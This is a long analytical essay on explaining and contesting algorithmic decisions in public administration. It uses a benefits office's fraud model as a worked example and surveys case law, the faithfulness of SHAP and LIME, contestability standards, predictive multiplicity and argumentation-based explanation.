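This might not help our household even if it moved to Denver. The statute covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which could well include a model that flags claims. The rules are not yet final, and a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

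### Reasons given at the time

A court reviewing an official decision will ask for the reasons the officials had when they made it. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered the government's attempt to end DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. The Department of Homeland Security had announced the decision in 2017, saying the programme was illegal. Nine months later, a new secretary issued a memorandum adding policy reasons. The Court refused to consider the new reasons. An agency "may elaborate later" on the reasons it gave, but it must make a new decision if it wants to rely on different ones.

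The Court was partly concerned that people challenging a decision, and the judges hearing them, would have to respond to reasons that kept changing. English courts take a similar but less strict approach. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council refused to house a family, then defended the refusal in court on different grounds from those in its letter. The Court of Appeal held that later evidence could clarify the stated reasons but should rarely replace them.

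This matters for AI explanations because a program can generate many of them at any time, including after the decision. Suppose the officer writes in her letter only that the office suspects undeclared income, and before the hearing the office uses a language model to explain why the claim looked suspicious. The explanation may be sensible, but it can't be the officer's reason, because it didn't exist when she decided.

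Rerunning SHAP on the same version of the model with the same inputs would be better evidence. It would show the court how the model reached the score of 0.82, and the result would be much the same as on the day of the decision. It still wouldn't show that the officer had relied on the deposits rather than the two house moves, unless she had seen the breakdown and made a note at the time. She could later expand on that note without giving new reasons.

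The timing rule matters most where a court can only review a decision. But a British benefits tribunal usually decides the case afresh, so it could consider the care-home invoices whatever the letter said.

### What must the record preserve?

If the reasons at the time are the ones that count, somebody has to write them down. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes that a record is adequate if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, judge how far to rely on it, reproduce it (or see why that isn't possible) and challenge it. The record must also be true, but it can be adequate even if the decision was wrong. EU law makes the same distinction, treating inadequate reasons as a procedural defect separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

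To work out which questions a record must answer, Brandes removes one answer at a time and asks what the reader can no longer do. Brandes then applies the resulting ten questions to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict someone's content. The format of the Act's public database fully answers four of the questions, partly answers two and leaves four unanswered, including how to challenge the decision. In 18 of 25 real statements, each from a different platform, the free text didn't explain why the item fell under the rule. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so these figures are rough, though a missing explanation is easy to spot.

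Software can catch some defects in such records, but it cannot detect a record that is complete and false. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each version with a single defect. The standard validation check caught every version with a required field missing and none of the others. It accepted a record whose rule, limits and route of challenge were all empty. More elaborate checks caught more. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

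A good record of the household's case would include the office's rule that unexplained deposits count as income, the documents the officer read, and a note that she hadn't checked where the money came from. That note would embarrass the office, but it would be the most useful part of the file for anyone advising the claimant.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US federal agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" documenting each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update to a model amounted to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo doubts that courts can keep up by demanding ever more procedure for each decision. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact",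 and one recent change to an air-pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page preamble.

The point about updates is a good one. If the developer retrained the fraud model so that late reports counted twice as much, the office would have changed its policy toward claimants without a vote or a written record. An audit might also reveal mistakes the model makes repeatedly. But deferring to audits is riskier for the individual. A model can be right about 95% of flagged claims and pass its audit, and a judge impressed by the audit may look less closely at a household in the other 5%. A record of each decision would need to accompany the dossier.

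### Who holds the evidence?

Most of these duties fall on organisations rather than on the person who signs the decision. The GDPR binds the "controller" of the data, and the AI Act and Colorado's statute bind developers and deployers. The officer has to speak at the hearing, but the officer's organisation has the legal duty to explain, and the company that built the model has most of the technical evidence.

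The Court of Justice saw this problem in *SCHUFA*. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information. The EU's data protection authorities nevertheless expect a lender that relies on a credit score to be able to explain the score and its rationale, according to guidance quoted by State and colleagues. The Court's solution was to treat the score itself as a decision, which makes the credit agency answerable too. That works when the score largely determines the outcome. When an officer weighs it against other evidence, as is generally preferred, her office still has the duty to explain.

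Colorado's statute requires developers to give deployers the information they reasonably need for their disclosures, along with instructions for human review. But a developer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the deployer that it has withheld something, and the deployer owes the consumer details of the system only to the extent that the developer has provided them. The developer and the deployer could therefore both comply with the law while the person who lost the job or the loan learned mainly that some information was missing.

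Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much of it the person affected by the decision may see. This procedure does little for an officer who needs the information months earlier, when she is deciding whether to stop someone's rent money. The American case of *Loomis* raised a similar secrecy problem over a risk score used at sentencing.

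Public bodies can't always blame the supplier for what they don't know about a system. When South Wales Police tried out facial recognition in public places, the manufacturer wouldn't reveal what data it had used to train the software. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the company might have understandable commercial reasons for refusing, but held that the police still had their own legal duty to investigate whether the software was biased. A benefits office would do well to demand this information before it buys a model, because the officer will have no bargaining power by the time of a hearing.

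## Must an explanation show how the model worked, or is a sound justification enough?

Even if the developer discloses everything and the officer learns exactly how the model produced 0.82, it isn't obvious that she should include any of this in her letter. The household wants to know why its payments stopped, and a good answer might mention only the bank deposits and the rule on undeclared income. Some researchers think people affected by a decision mainly need reasons of that kind. Others think an answer that leaves out the model can hide the real reason for the decision.

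### What judges have to reveal

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) compares AI systems with judges. A judge may reach a view partly through intuition or personal bias, then write a judgment that relies on facts and law. Philosophers call reaching a conclusion the "context of discovery" and giving reasons for it the "context of justification". Górski thinks explainable AI often offers people the equivalent of the neuron firings behind a judge's ruling, which nobody asks to see. A borrower who is refused a loan needs a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, with an argument that connects them.

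The duty to give reasons in public law requires much the same. According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), a public authority must justify the legal grounds for its decision and how it applied them to the facts, so that the citizen can understand and contest the decision. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring legally valid justifications from AI systems too, and notes that technical explanation methods are often unreliable. If the officer copied the SHAP sum into her letter, the household would learn that its deposits added 0.35 to a score, but not which rule treats deposits as income.

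Górski argues that borrowers should get a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title. Górski also compares a credit score to expert evidence. A Polish court may depart from an expert's opinion, and it can't justify a judgment merely by reporting the expert's conclusion.

The comparison with experts also supports requiring an explanation to show how the model worked. When a court relies on an expert, the parties can usually question the expert's methods, and a bank that relies on a score should expect similar questions. Courts also sometimes consider what might lie behind a judgment. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties generally has to step aside, however well argued the ruling would have been. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a familiar complaint that judgments are just the judge's policy preferences presented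 as law. Nobody can test that complaint by having a judge decide the same case afresh with one fact changed, but the benefits office can run that kind of test on its model in seconds. The only reason we don't demand causal accounts from judges may be that we can't get them.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that an explanation must show how the model worked, because to contest a decision, a person has to find a specific point of disagreement in the reasoning that produced it. LIME and SHAP explanations are post-hoc, so someone who refutes one has refuted only an approximation of the model.

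This is too strong when a person makes the final decision. As with the false claim about a lodger, refuting an unfaithful account can be enough to get the letter withdrawn, although the model would still flag the next family with the same arrangement.

### What counts as faithful?

Leonelli's objection depends on how far the account strays from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. This is hard to test, because nobody has a separate record of the model's reasoning to compare it with. They found that researchers' tests relied on three assumptions:

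- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method therefore fails if it explains two such models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method therefore fails if it gives different accounts of near-identical cases with the same output.
- Some inputs matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the inputs with the most credit should therefore change the output, and deleting those with the least should not.

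None of these assumptions is safe. The office's fraud model and the points scorecard both flag the household, but they calculate the result differently. Even if they agreed on every claim, a method that explained them identically would be wrong about at least one. The independence assumption fails because deposits and moves interact in the fraud model.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or kinds of input, and to ask how much is enough for practical use. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people. Software could, for example, highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with it, because the highlighted punctuation would make them distrust the wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do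 with how the model works. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge looking at a reoffending prediction.

### Why post-hoc methods go wrong

Like LIME, many post-hoc methods fit a simple model to a small region around the case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, measure the error, or local loss, as the share of cases in that region on which the simple model and the original disagree. If 200 claims resemble the household's and the two models disagree on whether to flag 30 of them, the local loss is 15%. Shrinking the region reduces the error but makes the explanation less informative. If the region contained only the household's claim, there would be no error, but the officer would learn only that the model had flagged it.

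Rudin argued that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the reader doesn't know which cases fall in the other 10%. An explanation can also predict the outputs well while being wrong about which inputs the model uses, so it can hide a bias or suggest one that isn't there. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

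Rudin's claim doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. The counterfactual about the late report is exactly true, as the office could confirm by rerunning the household's claim, but it leaves a lot out.

Attributions can also change when the prediction doesn't. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the classifier fixed and grouped one input, age, into bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94%, depending on the set-up, it stayed the same while the SHAP values changed substantially. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs on the same data, and in four of the six set-ups, banding age changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning it did.

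Different methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. It adds that many of these methods measure different things, so agreement would be strange. That is a fair defence, but an officer who gets one chart headed "reasons for flag" won't know which quantity it shows or which input another method would have ranked first.

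Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't avoid the problem, since its account can be unfaithful too.

### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company developing skin-cancer software with doctors wants them to understand the software, but a bank that has refused a customer a loan does not want to help that customer prove discrimination.

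A bank can choose among many plausible explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one person's income prediction and got four markedly different charts. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. They conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique "true reason" for its output. They think an examiner who can query the model should ignore the supplied explanations and test the model directly.

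The advice to test directly seems right, partly because some questions about a model can be answered even when there is no unique reason for its output. For example, anyone with access to the model can find out for certain whether a different input would have changed this household's score.

Later research has confirmed that outsiders can check little without that access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked whether claimants or charities could pool their decisions and explanations and look for inconsistencies. To check an explanation, they would need several cases from the small region it describes. When a model has many inputs, those regions can contain so few cases that the pool would have to be impractically large. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model itself.

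Even an auditor with good access may miss selective explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, simulated a provider who claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's code found no departures from the stated rule in the first ten cases, and eight in the first 100. Hinns and colleagues therefore favour standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect cheating afterwards.

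Cryptography can enforce part of such a procedure. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank commits in advance to one model without revealing it. With each explanation, the bank supplies a proof that it ran the agreed version of LIME on that model. Producing a proof took up to a minute and a half, and checking one took 0.12 seconds. The system would stop a bank from explaining a model other than the one it used. But the proof shows only that the bank did the calculation correctly, and a correctly calculated LIME explanation can still describe the model badly.

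The benefits officer is on both sides of this conflict. She gets the explanation from a developer that wants to keep its contract, and she passes it on to a household that may use it against her office.

### Replacing the model

Górski, Rudin and Leonelli all distrust technical explanations but propose different remedies. Górski would add legal reasons. Rudin would use models that people can read directly, at least for high-stakes decisions based on well-structured data, where simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. The three-rule list mentioned earlier predicted rearrest in data from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin considered banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good readable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model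 to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

The officer would probably notice if a scorecard gave points for living in certain postcodes. She might miss the connection if it instead gave points for moving house, which people in those postcodes did more often. Reading a model shows which facts it uses, but not what those facts stand in for. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified. Researchers once made that claim about attention, the mechanism many language models use to weight the words they read, but others later cast doubt on it.

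Leonelli thinks Rudin's remedy was proposed too early to account for language models, which institutions now use on documents that no decision tree could process. Leonelli proposes that the language model only extract facts, and that a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify beforehand, draw the conclusion. In an invented benefits case, the language model reports that an applicant is unemployed but may have a regular income. The network rates this combination as unlikely, so the language model rereads the income documents. This time it finds no income, and the network puts the probability of eligibility at 0.87. An applicant who disagrees can challenge a particular entry, such as the contribution record.

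For our household, that would mean challenging an entry that recorded the sister's transfers as income. The design is only a proposal, and Leonelli says nobody can yet reliably translate ordinary language into the network's variables. A badly specified network would also produce coherent but wrong accounts, and officials might trust them more because they looked orderly.

### A flag that came from the postcode

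Now suppose the developer updates the fraud model without telling the officer. The model now adds 0.20 to the score of any claim from certain eastern postcodes, including the household's. The household's claim still scores 0.82, but the same claim from a western address would score 0.62, too low for a flag.

She asks for a SHAP explanation, and the developer has to choose which past claims to compare this one with. A quarter of the city's claims come from the eastern postcodes, and apart from their location they resemble the rest.

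| Claims used for comparison | Base value | Postcode | All other facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Eastern postcodes only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Across the city the average claim gets 0.05 for its postcode, so this one gets credit for the remaining 0.15. Among eastern claims everyone gets 0.20, so the postcode makes no difference and disappears into the base value. Both sums are correct. A developer who preferred not to discuss postcodes could supply the eastern comparison and say that it compares like with like. (Bordt and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing the comparison group moves almost all the credit from one feature to another.)

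Whichever sum she sees, the officer can write that the household's deposits exceed its declared income by £600 a month, that she has found no explanation for them, and that the office's rules treat unexplained deposits as income. All of this could be true when she writes it, but whether it is enough depends on what she did beforehand.

If she asks where the money came from and relies on the documents, she can justify her decision without explaining how the model worked. For this household, she would find the care-home invoices and have no reason to stop the payments. If a neighbour's £600 turned out to be undeclared wages, the payslips would justify a reduction regardless of how the model used the postcode.

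The neighbour could still ask why the office had looked. Suppose there are 1,000 eastern and 1,000 western claims, with 40 cases of undeclared earnings in each group. Because of the postcode effect, the model flags 200 eastern claims and 50 western ones. Officers check every flagged claim properly and find 30 eastern cases and 10 western ones. All 40 letters are well justified. But 170 honest eastern households had to hand over their bank statements, compared with 40 western ones. The checks also missed 30 western households with undeclared earnings, compared with 10 eastern ones.

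No single letter would reveal this, because the unfairness is in how claims are selected. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare-benefits cases, in which opaque risk tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". More careful officials would have protected some of those families from wrong decisions, but not from unfair selection. To find a postcode effect, the office would have to rerun a large batch of claims with the postcodes changed and count how many flags appear or disappear, which doesn't require SHAP.

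The justification also falls short if the score changes the officer's decision. Suppose the household sends in the sister's transfers but can't find the invoices. Going by the documents alone, the officer would allow another two weeks. Instead, she stops the payments now because of the 0.82 score, and her letter leaves out that reason and mentions only the deposits. She had already seen the deposits, the moves and the late report in the file, so the score added only the postcode and the model's way of weighing the other facts. By relying on it, she in effect counted the deposits a second time and took the address into account.

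She may not realise that the score swayed her. Writing down a provisional decision before she sees the score would help, although if she received the file because it was flagged, she already knows roughly what the score is. Brandes cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who has suggested that officials may need some way to show they didn't simply adopt a system's output.

### What the officer would receive and record

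The three positions would give the officer different materials and ask her to keep different records.

| Position | What she receives | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The documents and the applicable rules | The facts she found, the rule she applied, and how the rule applies to those facts |
| Faithful explanation | The score, the inputs that affected it, and the results of tests on the explanation | The score and explanation as she saw them, the model version, the method and comparison group, and the weight she gave the score |
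| Readable model | The full scorecard and the facts entered for this claim | The points for each fact, any entry she corrected, and anything relevant that the scorecard omits |

An office that keeps the opaque model could use the justification alone when its officers really decide from the documents, provided that someone else regularly tests how the model selects claims. If an officer treats the score as evidence, she also needs a tested account of what went into it, and she should say in the letter that she relied on the score. If nobody can give her that account, she should leave the score out of her decision.

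All of this depends on her describing truthfully how she decided, and courts care most about the reasons she had at the time. Brandes points out that a record can only be checked against something outside it, such as a second record the decision-maker doesn't control. In the benefits office, this could be an automatic log of when she opened the score, opened the bank statements, and wrote the decision.

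## What information lets a decision be challenged and overturned?

A log of what the officer read may show that she decided properly, but it won't restore the household's payments. To get them restored, the household needs evidence that the officer or a tribunal would have to accept. Research on explanations has focused more on recourse, which means getting a different decision next time.

Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision, at least for practical purposes, while someone contesting it says it was wrong from the start. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote argue that the two aims need different facts. Advice about the future has to concern things people can change, such as filing on time, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't easily change, such as race or age. When the fraud model penalised eastern postcodes,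 the same claim from a western address would not have been flagged. That difference is a good reason to complain, though nobody should have to move house because of it.

### Three standards for one decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König try to define contesting as precisely as other researchers have defined recourse. They hold a decision-maker to its own principles. For example, if an office wants to stop payments only to people with undeclared income, it can hardly object to a challenge from a claimant who shows that she has none.

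The office can't observe undeclared income directly, so it has to estimate a probability and accept some risk of being wrong. Its threshold, written τ, expresses how much risk it accepts. If we read the fraud score as a probability, a threshold of 0.70 means that the office will act even when there is a 30% chance that the household is honest. Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish three decisions:

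- The **normatively correct** decision matches the truth. It is *y*, which is 1 (stop the payments) if the household has undeclared income and 0 if it doesn't.
- The **epistemically correct** decision follows from the true probability, *p(x)*, that a household with these facts has undeclared income. It is 1 if *p(x)* > τ.
- The **actual** decision uses the model's estimate of that probability and the facts on file, either of which may be wrong. It is 1 if the estimate exceeds τ.

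Suppose 75% of households with the same deposits, moves, late report and length of claim have undeclared income. Flagging this household is then epistemically correct, because 75% is above the threshold, but normatively incorrect, because the £600 isn't income. If the true share were 60%, the flag would be incorrect by both standards.

A decision is contestable if it differs from either of the two correct decisions. The two weaker levels below these concern similar cases rather than the household's own.

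| Level | What the household can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | It has no undeclared income | Facts the model ignored |
| Epistemic | Its true facts don't justify a flag | Wrong inputs, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere contestable" | The model gets the decision wrong for some similar claim | Counterfactuals or anchors that clash with a sound intuition |
| "Somewhere inaccurate" | The model gets the probability wrong for some similar claim | LIME weights that clash with a sound intuition |

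According to Freiesleben and colleagues, only the first two levels give the office grounds to reverse its decision, since most models make mistakes somewhere.

### An error somewhere nearby

Explanations are supposed to help people contest decisions by revealing something that clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found a refused applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. The tree would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 38 marks more. (It was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone, so absurd decisions were easy to find.) The tree has clearly made a mistake, but the mistake may be accepting the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

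They prove a version of this point for three methods, each time assuming that the human intuition is correct. The first intuition is that very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual that breaks this rule shows that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one.

The second is that a change should never have the opposite effect from the one we expect. For example, asking for more money should not make approval more likely. If LIME gives a feature a weight with the wrong sign, and fits the model closely enough, then the model gives the wrong probability for at least one nearby case, though its decisions in all nearby cases could still be right.

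The third is that certain facts are sufficient for a particular decision. An anchor may show that the model treats other facts as sufficient for the opposite decision. If enough cases have both sets of facts, the model must be wrong about some of those cases, but not necessarily about this one.

Their counterexamples use a single fact about a loan applicant, *x*, which equals the true probability of repayment. The bank lends when the model's estimate of that probability is above 0.5. The estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused. Someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is mistakenly given a loan. The refused applicant could point to this near neighbour and complain of inconsistency, but would still have no claim to a loan. At 0.60, the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, so LIME gives the wrong sign, but the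 model correctly approves everyone nearby.

The household could face the same difficulty. Suppose the model wouldn't have flagged its claim if its excess deposits had been £495 instead of £600. The office could remove the inconsistency by flagging both claims.

The proofs are sound, but their assumption about similar people can't hold for every similar pair, because any office with a threshold treats some nearly identical claims differently, even if it knows every probability exactly. The existence of a counterfactual therefore doesn't by itself prove that a decision was wrong. But if the assumption does hold for a particular pair, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, which is a much better reason to look again than the phrase "an error somewhere" suggests.

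How much evidence the household needs also depends on whether it wants the decision reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish a "triggering" standard for starting a review from an "overturn" standard for reversing the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, which a suspicious counterfactual can meet. Freiesleben and colleagues are concerned with reversing the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections such as discrimination, where counterfactuals are strongest. If changing only an applicant's race would have changed the result, the applicant doesn't need to prove that the model's probability was wrong. Huang and Grote think such a counterfactual could be enough to demand that the decision be revoked, even if race wasn't the main factor.

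### Wrong facts, missing facts and rival models

The simplest way to get a decision reversed is to show that the office has its facts wrong. Suppose the household has a dated receipt showing that its income report was on time. Rerunning the model with the correct date gives 0.64, and the flag disappears. This argument assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right facts, but an office that relies on the model can hardly deny that. The correction must also change the result. Fixing an error in the recorded length of claim, for example, wouldn't remove the flag.

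Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to find such errors by seeing the data used about them and by testing a limited number of other inputs ("what-if" access). A conventional explanation can also help. A household that learns its late report counted against it knows to look for the receipt.

In the original story, the facts on file are correct but incomplete. Suppose the score of 0.82 is an accurate probability, so of 100 households with these recorded facts, 82 have undeclared income and 18 don't. Twelve of the 100 can produce care-home invoices that match their deposits, and only one of those twelve, or about 8%, has undeclared income. If the office ignores the invoices, it wrongly flags 18 honest households. If it accepts them, it wrongly flags seven and misses one real case, so its mistakes fall from 18 to eight.

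Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" and appeal to the principle that decisions should consider all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra facts never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose 72 of 100 households have undeclared income, and a new fact splits the households into two groups of 50, with 34 that have undeclared income in the first and 38 in the second. An office with a threshold of 0.70 flags everyone if it doesn't have the new fact, and makes 28 mistakes. If it has the fact, it clears the first group and makes 46 mistakes in total.

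This is consistent with the principle. Someone who chooses a threshold of 0.70 implicitly treats a wrongly stopped payment as 7/3 times as bad as a missed case. If we weight the mistakes this way, the total falls from about 65 to 62, so the new fact does help.

The office also has no statistics on care-home invoices, so the household has to persuade the officer that the invoices matter. It will send only the documents that help its case. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes the two sides' goals are aligned, and that it leaves open who should supply and assess evidence when they aren't.

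The remaining kind of evidence comes from models the office isn't using. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the developer trains 200 fraud models, varying the settings and the sample of past claims, and all are about as accurate as the one in use. 130 of them flag the household and 70 don't. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) call the share of models in the minority the conflict ratio. Here it is 70/200, or 0.35, and it can't exceed 0.5.

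Of the 200 models, 70 are wrong if the household's facts justify a flag, and 130 are wrong if they don't. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of misjudging this household. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result, assuming that the recorded facts are correct and that nobody has good reason to think the chosen model is better than the others.

The 35% is the chance of picking a bad model before anyone sees that model's answer, not the probability that this flag is wrong. The theorem also gives no threshold for the ratio above which the office should concede. A ratio of 0.35 is a good reason not to rely on the score, but it isn't evidence that the household is honest.

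Disagreement of this kind is common. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on data from the COMPAS reoffending tool and found that the trees' predictions differed for roughly 48% of people. A complete search found more than two million comparably good trees and raised this figure to 52%. Both figures count people for whom only one tree's prediction differed from the rest, so far fewer cases may be seriously in doubt.

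Developers can also influence the ratio through their choice of comparison models. In one experiment on US employment data, the best model was 77.6% accurate, and the researchers counted any model within ten percentage points of it as comparable. A narrower margin might have reduced the disagreement. Retraining on the same data and changing only the settings missed much of the disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the comparison models drawn at random from the plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the person whose case is in dispute.

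Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't help our household much, because all 200 models use the same four facts. They could all give the same result and still be wrong about the sister's money.

### The same checks before signing

Before signing a decision, the officer should look for evidence that would overturn it. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence for people challenging decisions, and the officer can easily use them as checks.

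| Check | What the officer can do alone | What she needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts on file right? | Compare them with the documents and ask the household | A way to rerun the score with corrected facts |
| Does the score ignore anything important? | Ask where the £600 comes from and where it goes | A list of the facts the model uses |
| Would equally good models agree? | Nothing | The conflict ratio for this claim |

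She could cover most of the first two checks in one letter. If the deposits have an innocent explanation, she can decide to continue the payments without rerunning the score.

The third check depends on the developer. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that developers supply a tool to calculate the conflict ratio for each person, and that organisations using the system add human oversight where the ratio is high. The calculation needn't take a lot of computing. In their tests on artificial data, 200 models trained on resampled data were enough to approximate the known ratios well.

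The paper argues that such a tool could help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which asks them to report accuracy for "specific persons". That reading is disputable because the full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so figures for age groups or regions might be enough. The paper accepts that its advice to the organisations using the system goes beyond what the Act requires.

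The ratio would be most useful for deciding which claims need extra time, but a low ratio would not justify skipping the letter.

### Does the GDPR already give people this evidence?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people express their point of view, and Freiesleben and colleagues connect this with a right to submit facts that the model ignored. They read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include what-if access, which lets people test how different inputs would change the result, and information about predictive multiplicity, where similarly accurate models give the same person different predictions. They also cite Recital 71, which says organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

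The case for giving people information is strongest when it would reveal wrong inputs, because their rights to see and correct their personal data apply whether or not a machine made the decision. *Dun & Bradstreet* also gives some support to what-if access, which lets people ask the model how different inputs would change the result. The Court was open to counterfactual answers, but one such answer from the credit agency is less than a right to put questions to the model.

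The claim about multiplicity is the most ambitious because it would require an organisation to train additional models to answer a question about one person. Recital 71 isn't binding by itself, and Article 22 generally won't apply if the officer really makes the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that organisations would object to the cost and the risk of exposing trade secrets. They reply that the right to contest a decision is almost meaningless without the necessary evidence, and that a decision may be unsuitable for automation if nobody can supply that evidence. This is a good argument for changing the law or buying different software, but a less convincing account of what a court would order today.

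### Letting the household ask the questions

Huang and Grote keep counterfactuals but change who chooses them. They start with cases where a single counterfactual, selected by the organisation, isn't much use. In one, Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. She would discover the error if the bank happened to give her a counterfactual about that ratio, but showing her the record would be easier and more reliable.

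In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have made that prediction if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him something specific to dispute, if he knows enough medicine to see why his condition matters.

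A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this discrimination, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly, from seven with three yes-or-no characteristics to 1,023 with ten.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a caseworker who understands the system and the law. In the benefits case, a caseworker might suggest trying another postcode, then setting the excess deposits to zero. In the original model, the second query would return 0.30. The household would then know to spend the hearing explaining the deposits rather than apologising for a late form.

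Queries are limited because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, but a small allowance may run out before the household finds anything. Caseworkers also cost money, and some people would use what they learned to game the system. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense and gaming is acceptable.

For a benefits office, the caseworker seems more useful than queries to the model. The household could have run many queries without learning that, under the office's rules, money passed on to a care home doesn't count as income.

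### Explanations that people can attack point by point

A caseworker would turn the household's information into an argument. Some researchers want the system itself to present its explanation as arguments, so that a challenger can dispute one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, think argumentation-based explanation suits legal decisions because courts hear counterarguments and exceptions before they rule, and new information can change the outcome. In the basic scheme they describe, an argument stands only if every argument attacking it falls. For example, an office might argue that a household's deposits show undeclared income, and the household might reply that the money goes to a care home. The office's argument then stands only if it can defeat that reply, perhaps by showing that the care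 home's invoices are for less than the deposits.

Such explanations need more computing power than simpler ones, and someone has to put the facts and rules into a formal structure. Prajescu and Confalonieri also admit that the explanations can be complicated, though they think software could give judges more detail than it gives laypeople. They leave tests with judges to future research.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that uses a language model for much of the formal work, and tests it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The language model reads clinical guidelines and writes general arguments for and against each treatment, giving each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition for when it applies. It then extracts the facts about a particular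 patient. The software drops the arguments that don't apply and uses a fixed formula to calculate how strongly to recommend each treatment.

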